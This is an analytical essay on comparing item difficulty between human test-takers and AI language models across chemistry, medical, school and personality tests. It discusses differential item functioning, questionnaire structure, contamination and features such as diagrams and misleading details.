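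### What the chemists saw in the flagged items

Two subject experts, one of whom leads the yearly national analysis of the chemistry final exam, studied the items that logistic regression had flagged. They thought the chatbots did well where a formal rule determines the answer. Item 12 can mislead students who hold the common misconception that table salt consists of atoms, but the chatbots avoided this mistake. Item 17 requires applying conservation of mass to the whole experimental system, not just the metal. Item 19 is about oxidation states, which one can work out by following a procedure.

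Items 6 and 7, where students had the advantage, use diagrams with conventions that students learn in class, such as leaving out the solvent molecules. Items 14 and 15 depend on understanding the wording. In item 15, the remark that the gas volumes "were measured under the same conditions" means that volumes are proportional to moles.

These readings are plausible, but the experts already knew which group each item favoured, and they did not examine any unflagged items for comparison. Almost any item has some feature that could explain a known result. The experts attributed the chatbots' failures on item 14 partly to its long chain of calculation, yet they praised the chatbots for keeping track of moles, volume and concentration through several stages on item 16. Their published analysis does not discuss item 22, on which the chatbots did worst. A fairer test would have given the experts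 all 22 items without the results and asked them to predict which group each item favoured.

If the experts are right about items 6 and 7, the chatbots' errors may have come from misreading the diagrams rather than from gaps in chemistry knowledge. Whether that counts against them depends on what the test is for. A chemistry teacher may consider diagrams part of the subject, but someone who wants a model to answer written chemistry questions doesn't need it to read them.

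### Six chatbots from two generations

All the published chatbot success rates are multiples of 1/96, which is consistent with 96 runs in total, 16 per chatbot. Zeinfeld and colleagues probably arrived at this number by thinning the data to about one chatbot run for every ten students. Regardless of the exact number, the runs came from only six systems.

Students differ in what they know, so someone who gets one chemistry question right is more likely to get another right. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested for the same pattern in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, running each 100 times on 500 MMLU questions. Among the borderline questions, those from the same subject had an average correlation of −0.018 for one model and 0.002 for the other, no higher than for other pairs of questions. The method can miss small clusters, and these models are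 much weaker than GPT-5.2. Still, runs that do better in a subject seem to do so by chance, not because they know more about it. In the DIF study, each run produced all its answers in one list, so a slip such as misnumbering the questions could have linked some of them, but that would not mean the runs differed in knowledge as students do.

Pooling older and newer chatbots causes a separate problem. The chatbots answered item 6 correctly 48% of the time, which could mean that all six got it right about half the time, or that the three newer ones nearly always succeeded and the three older ones nearly always failed. In the latter case, the item would mostly reflect progress between generations. The generations also differ in total score, so a DIF test compares the older chatbots with weak students and the newer ones with strong students. An item that newer chatbots have mastered and older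 ones have not will then show non-uniform DIF, which logistic regression detected in seven of the ten flagged exam items. Zeinfeld and colleagues also tried their method on the older chatbots alone, but their published item results pool all six.

The newer chatbots may also have seen some of the items in training, as the paper acknowledges. That could explain some of their successes, perhaps including the perfect score on item 20, but not why they fell so far behind students on items 6, 7 and 22.

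These limits mostly affect how far the result generalises. On the chemistry test, no single set of item difficulties fit both the students and these six chatbots, which were given a PDF and asked only for a list of answers. We don't know whether a newer model would miss the same items, though there is some reason to expect improvement on questions that depend on reading figures.

### Health and school exams

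*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) used a larger set of items, 839 questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. It tested 12 configurations, with GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude 4.5 in three sizes, each with two prompts. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. The rank correlation between human and model success rates was 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45).

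The correlation of 0.40 does not by itself show that invariance failed, because ties among the items lower it. All 12 configurations correctly answered the same 81% of the items, so any differences in difficulty among those items are hidden. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón therefore simulated the correlation to expect if people and models shared one scale and the models had the same advantage on every item. The simulation gave 0.63, with a predictive interval from 0.59 to 0.66, which is clearly higher than the observed value.

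This method neatly avoids having to choose an anchor. The simulation allows for a constant advantage, which no set of answers could reveal, and tests whether any other difference remains. The result depends on how realistic the simulation is. The 12 configurations came from four models, were run once each, and probably shared many mistakes. If so, their pooled success rates carry less information about difficulty than those of 12 unrelated test-takers. That would lower the correlation even if people and models shared a single scale, and a simulation that ignored this effect would predict too high a correlation.

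The Spanish exam results support one part of the chemists' explanation. Even when models received the images, their odds of success on questions with images were about a third of their odds on questions without them. In some trials the images were withheld and the odds fell further, to about a ninth, so the models were getting some useful information from the images.

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) made an earlier comparison using questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a set of tests given to American schoolchildren. On the same questions, the item response models used to describe students' answers worked well for students but poorly for language models. For students, the correlations between predicted and actual success rates were close to 1. For language models, the correlations between predicted success rates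 and the probabilities they assigned to the right answers were low, only occasionally significant, and negative on some fourth-grade history items. Some of the item sets were small, and a few significant results would turn up by chance among so many comparisons.

### Whether the answers go together in the same way

The exam studies compare item difficulties. Invariance can also fail at the configural level, when items group together differently in people and in language models. Researchers check this with *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few underlying traits, or factors, that could explain why some answers tend to rise and fall together. Much of this work on language models uses personality questionnaires, which have no right answers.

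In a 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues gave language models a 50-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. People's answers sort into five factors, but the models' answers did not. The models also often agreed with opposite statements, calling themselves both introverted and extraverted.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer and colleagues, June 2026) found the same habit across 56 models and 29 questionnaires and tasks. Questionnaires often measure a trait with some statements that express it and others that express its opposite. People who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other (correlations from −0.69 to −0.82), but for the models the correlations were positive (0.61 to 0.81). According to the summary in *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring models' cultural values, response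 bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. Most of the apparent personality differences between models were differences in how readily they agree.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in large language models through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models on two established personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar traits in the models, and that the models may not have these traits at all. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025) had a similar result with a humour questionnaire. None of the six models reproduced the questionnaire's four styles of humour, although small groups of human participants agreed closely with one another.

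Standard checks of a questionnaire's quality can miss all this, including *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how consistently the items of a scale go together and has a maximum of 1. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which alpha looked good for three models, although the five-factor structure fitted their answers far too poorly to be acceptable. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026), model-generated personas rated their own computer skills on a scale that had been calibrated on people. Alpha was 0.965 for people and 0.944 for the personas, so the two sets of answers seem about equally good. Yet people chose the lowest rating 21% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the personas. About one person in seven gave the lowest rating to every skill, and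 no persona did. The personas' average was 2.4 units higher on the human scale, but this comparison presupposes invariance, so it cannot be evidence for it.

Some questionnaires do better. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested whether language models can stand in for survey respondents, found that questions about work performance kept their human factor structure. The authors compared structures with *Tucker's φ*, a measure of how similar two sets of loadings are:

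φ = Σ(x × y) / √(Σx² × Σy²)

Here x and y are an item's loadings in the two groups, and the sums run over the items. Identical loadings give a φ of 1, but φ can also be high for loadings that have little in common. If three items have loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in people and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 in models, φ is still 0.96 even though the order is reversed. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the models' average φ was 0.86, which passes the usual threshold of 0.85 for fair similarity. But random matches averaged 0.76, and ten of the models did no better than chance.

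The follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), found that language models' answers to different items were too strongly correlated. The average correlation between two items was 0.36 for the typical model and 0.22 for people. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the models' answers but just over a quarter of the variation in people's. The models seem to answer from a general impression, such as that the employee is contented, where real employees would distinguish between, for example, energy and dedication.

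A questionnaire can be useful without being invariant if its scores predict what a model does. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether they do with 11 models and four tasks. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, models' answers about whether they intended to perform a particular action matched their behaviour about as well as people's answers match theirs. Big Five scores matched behaviour less well. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the match held only for some kinds of behaviour.

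### From questionnaires to ability tests

Many of the problems with personality questionnaires have no close counterpart on exams. A model that agrees with every statement gets a strange personality profile, but a chemistry question has no statement to agree with. The closest equivalent is a preference for a certain answer letter, which *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* identifies as one source of linked errors. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, this preference does little to raise the model's score.

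Many questionnaire items also may not make sense for a language model. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* gives the example "I like to go to parties" and leaves open whether models need different questionnaires or have no stable dispositions to measure. The paper limits its conclusions to personality and risk-taking. A question about gas volumes, by contrast, doesn't presuppose a body or a social life, and a model's answer is right or wrong regardless of what the model is like inside.

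There is also some evidence that models' abilities have a coherent structure. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 benchmark items and settled on three factors, which stayed stable across random splits of the data. It interpreted them as quantitative reasoning, practical common sense and resistance to common misconceptions. Personality questionnaires have not produced such a clear structure. But each of these three factors mostly matches one benchmark: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular errors). The factors could therefore partly reflect differences in the benchmarks' formats, or in which benchmarks each model may have trained on. The analysis also included no people, so it can't show whether people's abilities have the same structure.

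The warning about reliability does carry over. A model's scores on a chemistry exam may be consistent and still reflect a different mixture of abilities from a student's. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some of their DIF may arise because the tests measure more than one ability. Students learn chemistry together with its diagrams and conventional phrases, so their abilities in these areas are probably correlated, and one total score can represent them all. A chatbot may know reactions far better than it can read figures. If so, that gap would cause both the item reversals and a different factor structure. Six chatbots are far too few to test this on a 22-item exam, because factor analysis needs many test-takers of varying ability.

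## How far people and AI systems agree on which items are hard

Zeinfeld and colleagues showed that one set of item difficulties did not fit both people and chatbots, but with only 22 chemistry items and six chatbots, they could not show how common such mismatches are. Other researchers have compared people with models on hundreds or thousands of items. If people and models shared one scale, items would have the same order of difficulty for both, apart from noise. A mismatch too large for noise to explain is therefore evidence against invariance.

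### How the comparison works

Researchers fit an item response model to people's answers, fit it again to the answers of many AI models, and correlate the two sets of item difficulties. *Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposed this correlation as a measure of how closely models resemble a human population. Adding a constant to every difficulty in one set doesn't change the correlation, so researchers don't have to choose an anchor to align the two scales. Most later studies use a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the items by difficulty.

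Two groups can have the same total scores but find different questions hard, and correlating the question difficulties can show this. He-Yueya and colleagues took 150 students' answers to 50 maths questions and shuffled each student's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every student kept the same total, but the difficulties in the real and shuffled data correlated at only 0.07. The difficulties for two separate groups of 150 real students correlated at 0.93, which is about the most one could expect from models on this test. A mix of ten open models, with 15 runs each, had a much lower correlation with the students.

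"Difficulty for AI" means different things in different studies. Some researchers record which items models get wrong. Others ask a model to rate how hard an item would be for students, or to answer as an imagined student. Only the models' own mistakes bear directly on invariance. Measures of difficulty for people vary too, since many benchmarks come without human answers and researchers use school grades, expert ratings or question length instead.

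### Exams with results from real test-takers

In December 2025, Li, Chen and colleagues published *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, the largest comparison that uses both real human results and models' own answers. They gave four sets of exam questions to 21 models, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and fitted the simplest item response model to the results. The medical questions come from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and over 300 medical students had answered each one.

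| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation of human and model difficulty | Questions that over 90% of models got right | The same, among the third hardest for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medicine) | 667 | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

All four correlations are positive, but none is high. In medicine, how hard a question is for people barely predicts whether the models solve it. Nearly all of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students and, judging by the table, about 78% of the rest. The SAT data give human difficulty only as easy, medium or hard, but this has little effect on the correlation. If the three groups were equally large and the orderings agreed perfectly, the rank correlation would still be 0.94.

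A figure as low as 0.13 is not typical of all medical tests, since the correlation on the Spanish health exams was 0.40.

An older study, *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024), found much closer agreement. Six models answered college algebra questions, and the difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers correlated above 0.8 with those estimated from students' answers. The order of difficulty can therefore be similar for language models and people. GPT-3.5 was a fairly weak model, and algebra questions differ in how many steps and rules they need, which may help explain the result.

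*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* also used part of the Cambridge reading data. It recorded the probability that each of 18 models gave to the right option, rather than counting right answers. The study's highest correlations with students' success rates were on the questions for the lowest of four proficiency levels, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model.

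*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. Its six children's tasks test very different skills, including vocabulary, maths and mental rotation (recognising a shape after it has been turned). The researchers ran 22 models that accept images, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, at least ten times on each item.

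Models and children broadly agreed on which tasks were hard, but less than two random halves of the children agreed with each other. This comparison rests on only six tasks. Within a task, the correlations between item difficulty for models and for children were mostly positive but small. Children did relatively better on addition, and models on fractions. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models did better with solid ones. The rotation result deserves little weight because all the models scored close to chance on that task, so much of the variation in their scores was luck.

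### Grades, ratings and lengths in place of human results

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used far more models than any other study. It estimated the difficulty of every item in six benchmarks from a public leaderboard's results, which covered between 4,354 and 5,870 models per benchmark. Its proxies for human difficulty were question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, school grade and, for one set of science questions, expert ratings.

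Most of the correlations between proxies for human difficulty and model difficulty were close to zero or weakly positive. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on MATH (competition problems) and 0.49 for the number of steps on GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). But the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro.

Kordi and colleagues' data support the conclusion that proxies for human difficulty, such as question length, predict models' failures poorly. This is narrower than the paper's own conclusion, that what is hard for models differs from what people consider hard. People may not consider a long question hard, and the proxies did not consistently agree with one another. Even if the order of difficulty were identical for models and people, a proxy that correlated at 0.4 with people's actual success rates would correlate at only about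 0.4 with model difficulty.

Expert ratings of difficulty are a better substitute for test results than word counts are, but still a rough one. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that experts' estimates tend to agree only moderately with test results.

*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 2,000 difficult maths questions rated on a scale developed for competition problems. It reports a correlation of −0.52 between the rated level and the models' average accuracy at that level, meaning that accuracy tended to fall as difficulty rose. The published coefficients are exactly what ten levels would produce, and with ten points a rough 95% interval runs from −0.86 to 0.17. The question-by-question correlation between rated difficulty and the difficulty estimated from the models' answers is more informative.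 It was 0.34, and fell to 0.28 when the researchers used only 11 models, all from the Qwen family.

*Putnam-like dataset summary* (2025) found that models did better on level 4 problems than on level 3 problems, which are supposed to be easier. The problems were modelled on the Putnam, an American university competition. The study had no results from contestants on the same problems. The ratings may be wrong about how hard some problems are for people, and the models' results don't show which ones.

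### Asking models what students find hard

Trying out questions on students is slow and expensive for test developers, so several studies have asked models to estimate difficulty instead. These results are often cited as evidence about "human–AI difficulty alignment", but a model can rate a question as hard and still answer it correctly every time.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, used 1,031 questions from ENEM, the Brazilian national high-school exam, whose official difficulties come from students' answers. Ten models rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 10 but did not sit the exam. With the best of up to eight prompts for each model, the rank correlations between the ratings and the official difficulties ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. All ten models underestimated the questions' difficulty, most by about one point and OpenAI's o3 by about three.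 Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced smaller errors than any of the models, but it would not have ranked the questions. The models worked from English translations, with written descriptions in place of the pictures, so the original questions might have given somewhat better results.

More capable models aren't reliably better at judging item difficulty. In Li, Chen and colleagues' ratings on four exams, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44 and GPT-5 averaged 0.34. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a large reading and writing test, where GPT-4.1 was the most accurate and the newer GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

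Li, Chen and colleagues also checked whether a model's difficulty ratings predicted its own mistakes. On average, a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to what is hard for the model itself. Difficulties estimated from models' answers agree with people about as well as the ratings do, with both averaging 0.28 over the four exams. The paper's claim that these estimates agree less is true only for the better raters, such as GPT-4.1.

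Role-play gives much higher correlations. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had open models play a classroom of students at four skill levels answering 631 maths questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The simulated success rates correlated with those of real American students at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

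Acquaye and colleagues found that models weaker at mathematics made better simulated classrooms. The Gemma models, which did best, fit this pattern, but Llama 3 8B does not. It answered 81% of the questions correctly, about the same as the largest Gemma model, yet its correlations were only 0.42 to 0.44. Qwen2.5 32B answered 93% correctly and had higher correlations, from 0.51 to 0.62. The model family seems to matter at least as much as mathematical skill.

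Zhou and colleagues obtained an even larger improvement with 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash for a typical student's answers, the rank correlation was 0.24. When they told the model which of five skills each imagined student had mastered, such as borrowing from a whole number, the correlation rose to 0.86. It reached 0.90 when they also matched the mix of skills to that of the real students, but that version used information from the answers it was meant to predict.

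In these experiments, the errors come from the instructions. A model told that a student cannot borrow will fail the problems that need borrowing, in roughly the same order as real students. This is useful to test developers and shows that models contain much information about what students find hard. But 0.86 is not evidence that people and AI systems agree on which fraction problems are difficult, because without those instructions the model may solve all of them easily.

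### What noise and a narrow range do to a correlation

Difficulty estimates contain error, and error lowers correlations. The standard attenuation formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × model reliability)

*Reliability* is the correlation expected between difficulty estimates from two equally large samples of the same population. It is 0.93 for the 150 maths students in He-Yueya and colleagues' data. If the true correlation between human and model difficulty is 0.80, but the model estimates have a reliability of only 0.50, the observed correlation will be 0.80 × √(0.93 × 0.50), or about 0.55.

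The formula can also show, at least approximately for rank correlations, how unreliable the difficulty estimates would have to be for noise to explain a low correlation. If the human difficulties of the USMLE questions have a reliability of 0.95, the model difficulties would need a reliability of about 0.05 for noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to the observed 0.13. Two similar sets of 21 models would then barely agree on which questions were hard. This seems implausible, so most of the disagreement between people and models on the medical questions is probably real. Where the observed correlation is 0.3 to 0.4, noise could explain a larger share of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

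A narrow range of difficulty also lowers the correlation, even when the difficulty estimates are perfect. Suppose that each item's difficulty for models equals its difficulty for people plus a difference specific to that item, and that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.75. If the human difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1 / √(1² + 0.75²) = 0.80. If only items of middling difficulty are kept, so that the standard deviation of the human difficulties drops to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.75²) = 0.55, even though people and models disagree about each remaining item as much as before.

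Correlations from different tests are hard to compare because they depend on how widely the items range in difficulty. A test running from counting to fractions will show more agreement than one on fractions alone. The range of difficulty may also partly explain why agreement differs between tasks and items in *LEVANTE-bench*, since whole tasks can differ more in difficulty than the items within them.

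Estimates of item difficulty are especially noisy on easy tests, including when people take them. In He-Yueya and colleagues' Duolingo data, learners of Spanish got over 87% of the answers right. Difficulty estimates from groups of 500 learners correlated at only 0.74, compared with 0.93 for the much smaller groups of maths students.

### High correlations with many biased items

A high correlation between item difficulties for people and for models does not establish invariance either. The correlation would be 1 if every item were two units harder for models than for people of equal ability. It would also be 1 if the gaps between easy and hard items were twice as wide for models, even though the same difference in ability would then mean different things in the two groups.

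In the algebra study by Liu and colleagues, the item difficulties for GPT-3.5 had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those for students. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the two sets of difficulties differed by a root mean square of 1.90 units, on items that span only four units. Much of this difference could be a constant shift, which does not affect the correlation.

The difficulty of a single item can also differ a lot between people and AI systems. Suppose that item difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 logit in both groups and a correlation of 0.90. The difference in an item's difficulty between the groups then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.90)), or 0.45 logits. Under the ETS guidelines, differential item functioning (DIF) stops being negligible when the odds differ by a factor of 1.5, which corresponds to about 0.41 logits. If the differences follow a normal distribution,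 36% of the items exceed that limit, and on 12% the odds differ by a factor of more than two.

Simulations by He-Yueya and colleagues show the same thing. With 200 test-takers in each group and no DIF, the difficulties of 50 items correlated at 0.95 across the groups. When ten of the items had different difficulties in the two groups, the correlation was still 0.81. A test developer would want to know about those ten items, particularly if they all favoured the same group.

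### What happens as models improve

Work from 2024 suggested that better models might agree less with people on which items are hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* that items easier for people were generally easier for the language models of the time. But larger and more heavily trained models still made mistakes on easy items, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could trust them. In *Psychometric Alignment*, smaller models often matched people better than larger ones, but the models were playing the role of students, so the result is hard to apply to models answering as well as they can.

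The newer evidence on models' own answers shows no clear trend with model size. On the children's tasks, Tan and colleagues found slightly higher item correlations for larger models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* found no clear effect of size among models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used the probability of the right answer, which is a useful measure because it still varies between items when a model gets them all right.

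Ordinary scores do not have this advantage. Imagine a model that takes a test once and misses exactly the items that people find hardest. No model could agree with people better, but its results have only two values, right and wrong. If no two items are equally hard for people, the highest possible rank correlation is √(3p(1 − p)), where p is the share of items the model gets right:

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible rank correlation |
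|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 80% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.52 |
| 95% | 0.38 |
| 99% | 0.17 |

When a model answers every item correctly, no correlation can be calculated, because its scores don't vary. Tan and colleagues had this problem in maths, where GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every item in the analysis correctly. GPT-5 got 94.6% of the USMLE questions right, which leaves about 36 mistakes and limits the correlation to 0.39. If the correlation falls from one generation of models to the next, rising scores alone may therefore explain it.

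Adding weaker models to the sample restores some variation, but the resulting difficulty estimates largely reflect what those models find hard. The estimates can still be useful for newer models. When Kordi and colleagues tested Qwen3 models that had played no part in their estimates, accuracy fell steadily from the items that earlier models had found easiest to those they had found hardest. This doesn't show whether the pattern would hold for models several generations ahead.

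The better remedy is to use harder items, which the best models still fail fairly often. But most people would fail nearly all of those, and a human success rate close to zero is as uninformative as a model success rate close to 100%. Useful items would have to split both groups, with some skilled people and some strong models succeeding and others failing, and someone would have to pay enough skilled people to attempt them. None of the studies here includes the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and school exams would show little about which items are harder for those models.

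### Where the orderings match

People and AI systems agree best on the easy questions in written exams. Li, Chen and colleagues looked for questions that were among the easiest third for people but that fewer than half of the models got right. They found none in medicine or SAT reading and writing, and the share was 0.4% in the Cambridge data and 1.3% in SAT mathematics. This is partly because the models scored highly, so there were few questions of any kind that most of them got wrong. Still, if a written exam question is easy for people, one can be fairly confident that most models will answer it correctly.

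Knowing that a question is hard for people is much less useful for predicting whether models will answer it correctly. In medicine, the chance that nearly all models succeed falls from about 78% for all questions to 70% for hard ones. The drop is larger in SAT mathematics, from 55% for all questions to 32% for the hardest third. Mathematics also produced the highest correlation in the algebra study, so people and models may agree most there about which questions are hard. The competition ratings are too rough to show whether this agreement extends to very difficult problems.

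People and AI systems agree less, even on which items are easy, when the items include pictures. Most of the chemistry students could read the diagrams that the chatbots struggled with. In the children's maths task, models did worst on items that required counting objects in a picture, while the children had more trouble with multiplication and fractions.

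## Why an item can be easier for people than for models, or the reverse

Low correlations between item difficulty for people and for models show that different items are hard for each, but they don't explain why. The causes include the model's training, the item's wording or drawings, and how the tester ran the test.

### Items and near-copies in the training data

To limit contamination, developers filter copies of benchmark items out of their training data, but filters that compare strings of text miss reworded problems. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such near-copies in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than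 6.5% of the near-copies.

To measure the effect, they trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples. They then repeated the training with near-copies of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning puzzles, in place of some of the examples. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two versions of each model, in percentage points:

| Model | Puzzles with near-copies in training | All other puzzles |
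|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | +13.2 | +9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +15.3 | +11.4 |

Near-copies of some puzzles raised scores on the others too. A test for differential item functioning (DIF) could therefore detect only the difference of three to six points between the two groups of puzzles, while the gain of about ten points across the whole benchmark would look like ability.

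The experiment shows that contamination can inflate MuSR scores, but not that it has done so outside the experiment. Spiesberger and colleagues found no near-copies of MuSR in the data they searched, and they took the rate of near-copies for the experiment from MBPP. Olmo 3's gain is also partly because the version without near-copies got worse during training.

Contamination can't explain every high score. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) used a new 21-item physics test on relative motion that had never been online. They gave each item 30 times to each of three models. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. Both the models and the students had surely trained on similar textbook problems.

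### Recall, and tasks that a program can grade

An item that is hard for people because few of them remember the fact may be easy for a language model, which trains on more text than anyone could read. Medical students have a few years to learn their subject, and they forget much of it. This would help explain why, in one study, nearly all models solved most of the medical licensing questions that students found hardest, although the study did not separate recall from reasoning.

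Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, looked for features of MMLU questions that predict their difficulty for 1,000 open models. Questions with a higher density of names were harder in science and mathematics, but in other subjects neither names nor rare words made questions noticeably harder. Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures the retrieval of facts, but their evidence is weak. The nine features they used explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty across the benchmark. Models that were good at one group of subjects were also nearly always good at the other, with a correlation of 0.965 between the two abilities. The study had no human test-takers, so it can't show that recall explains the difference between models and people. A more direct test would let people look things up and check whether their disadvantage on an item disappeared.

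Another possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a great many scored attempts, so developers favour tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Benchmark builders favour these tasks for the same reason. A researcher at METR argued in January 2026 that any automatically gradable task can become a training task. A benchmark of such tasks would overestimate real-world performance unless it were more realistic than the developers' training tasks, which is hard to achieve.

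That argument doesn't rest on a measurement, but some evidence fits it. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. (The developers have since corrected this.) In METR's November results, models did well on tasks with checkable answers but designed no evaluation that METR's staff considered useful. Designing an evaluation differs from a coding task in other ways too, so the gap may not come from training.

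### Pictures, wrong options and misleading details

*Is AI Smarter than Chemistry Students?* (Mitchell, 2024) described an undergraduate project in which models were strongest on recall and calculation, while students tended to do well on problems with pictures. To study how models handle such problems, Tufino and colleagues told each model to describe the image, reason, and then choose an answer. They checked all 1,890 responses for errors at each stage. All of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers came with a wrong description of the picture.

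Extra reasoning mostly helped with the physics. Turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning mode raised its accuracy on a question about a pendulum in free fall from 60% to 100%, but its accuracy stayed near zero on item 4, where it had misread a drawing of a river. The models' descriptions of the pictures are an imperfect guide to what went wrong. On another item, Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 runs and still answered correctly every time, because the mistake affected only one of the wrong options.

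Test writers deliberately base wrong options on common misconceptions, which can make an item harder for people than for models. On items 9 and 11 of the physics test, about 40% of the students chose the same wrong option, but none of the 180 model runs on those two items did. On the chemistry item about whether table salt consists of atoms, Zeinfeld and colleagues recorded a success rate of 56% for students and 87% for chatbots.

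Models made more uniform mistakes on the physics test than students did, and often different ones. GPT-5.2 scored below 50% on five items, and its most common wrong answer differed from the students' on all five. A wrong option that separates strong students from weak ones may therefore do little to separate strong models from weak ones.

A misleading detail can also make an item harder for models. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. In a single run of each model, 42 of the 53 chose walking, which would leave the car at home. Only five models chose driving in all ten further runs. Of 10,000 people, 71.5% chose driving, so the question is easier for people than for most of these models, though many people also get it wrong.

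To test why this happens, *The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense. Mentioning a car wash moved models towards driving by roughly the same amount at every distance, but a short distance moved six of the seven more strongly towards walking. Hiding the distance moved all seven towards driving. So the need to bring the car affected the answers, but the usual rule of walking short distances outweighed it.

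*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 items with impossible premises, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, surrounded by irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Models failed more often on items with more numbers. Wu, Xue and colleagues tested no people and kept items because a model had failed them, so their results can't show whether these items are harder for models than for people, or how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

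They also concluded that the models had the necessary knowledge and failed to apply it. When they asked four models again, either pointing out the problem or asking about it without the distracting context, over 90% of the answers became correct. But they retested only cases in which the model had mentioned the problem and then gone along with the request. Those cases made up 16% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. In another 60%, it had never mentioned the problem, so it may have lacked the knowledge.

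### Language, and whether AI systems form one group

A single word can change an item's difficulty. The physics students came from an Italian university, while the models received an English translation. In item 1, the translation used "comoving" where the Italian meant that a reference frame was fixed to an object. GPT-5.2 got the item wrong in 97% of runs, although 87% of the students answered it correctly. After the researchers replaced "comoving" with "attached", GPT-5.2 got it right in 80% of runs. Both Gemini models scored 100% with either word.

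*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) measured the effect of translation on about 100 models, using 250 school maths problems from MGSM in 11 languages and 400 MMLU questions in seven. For each language, it used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages, then tested the remaining items for differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English.

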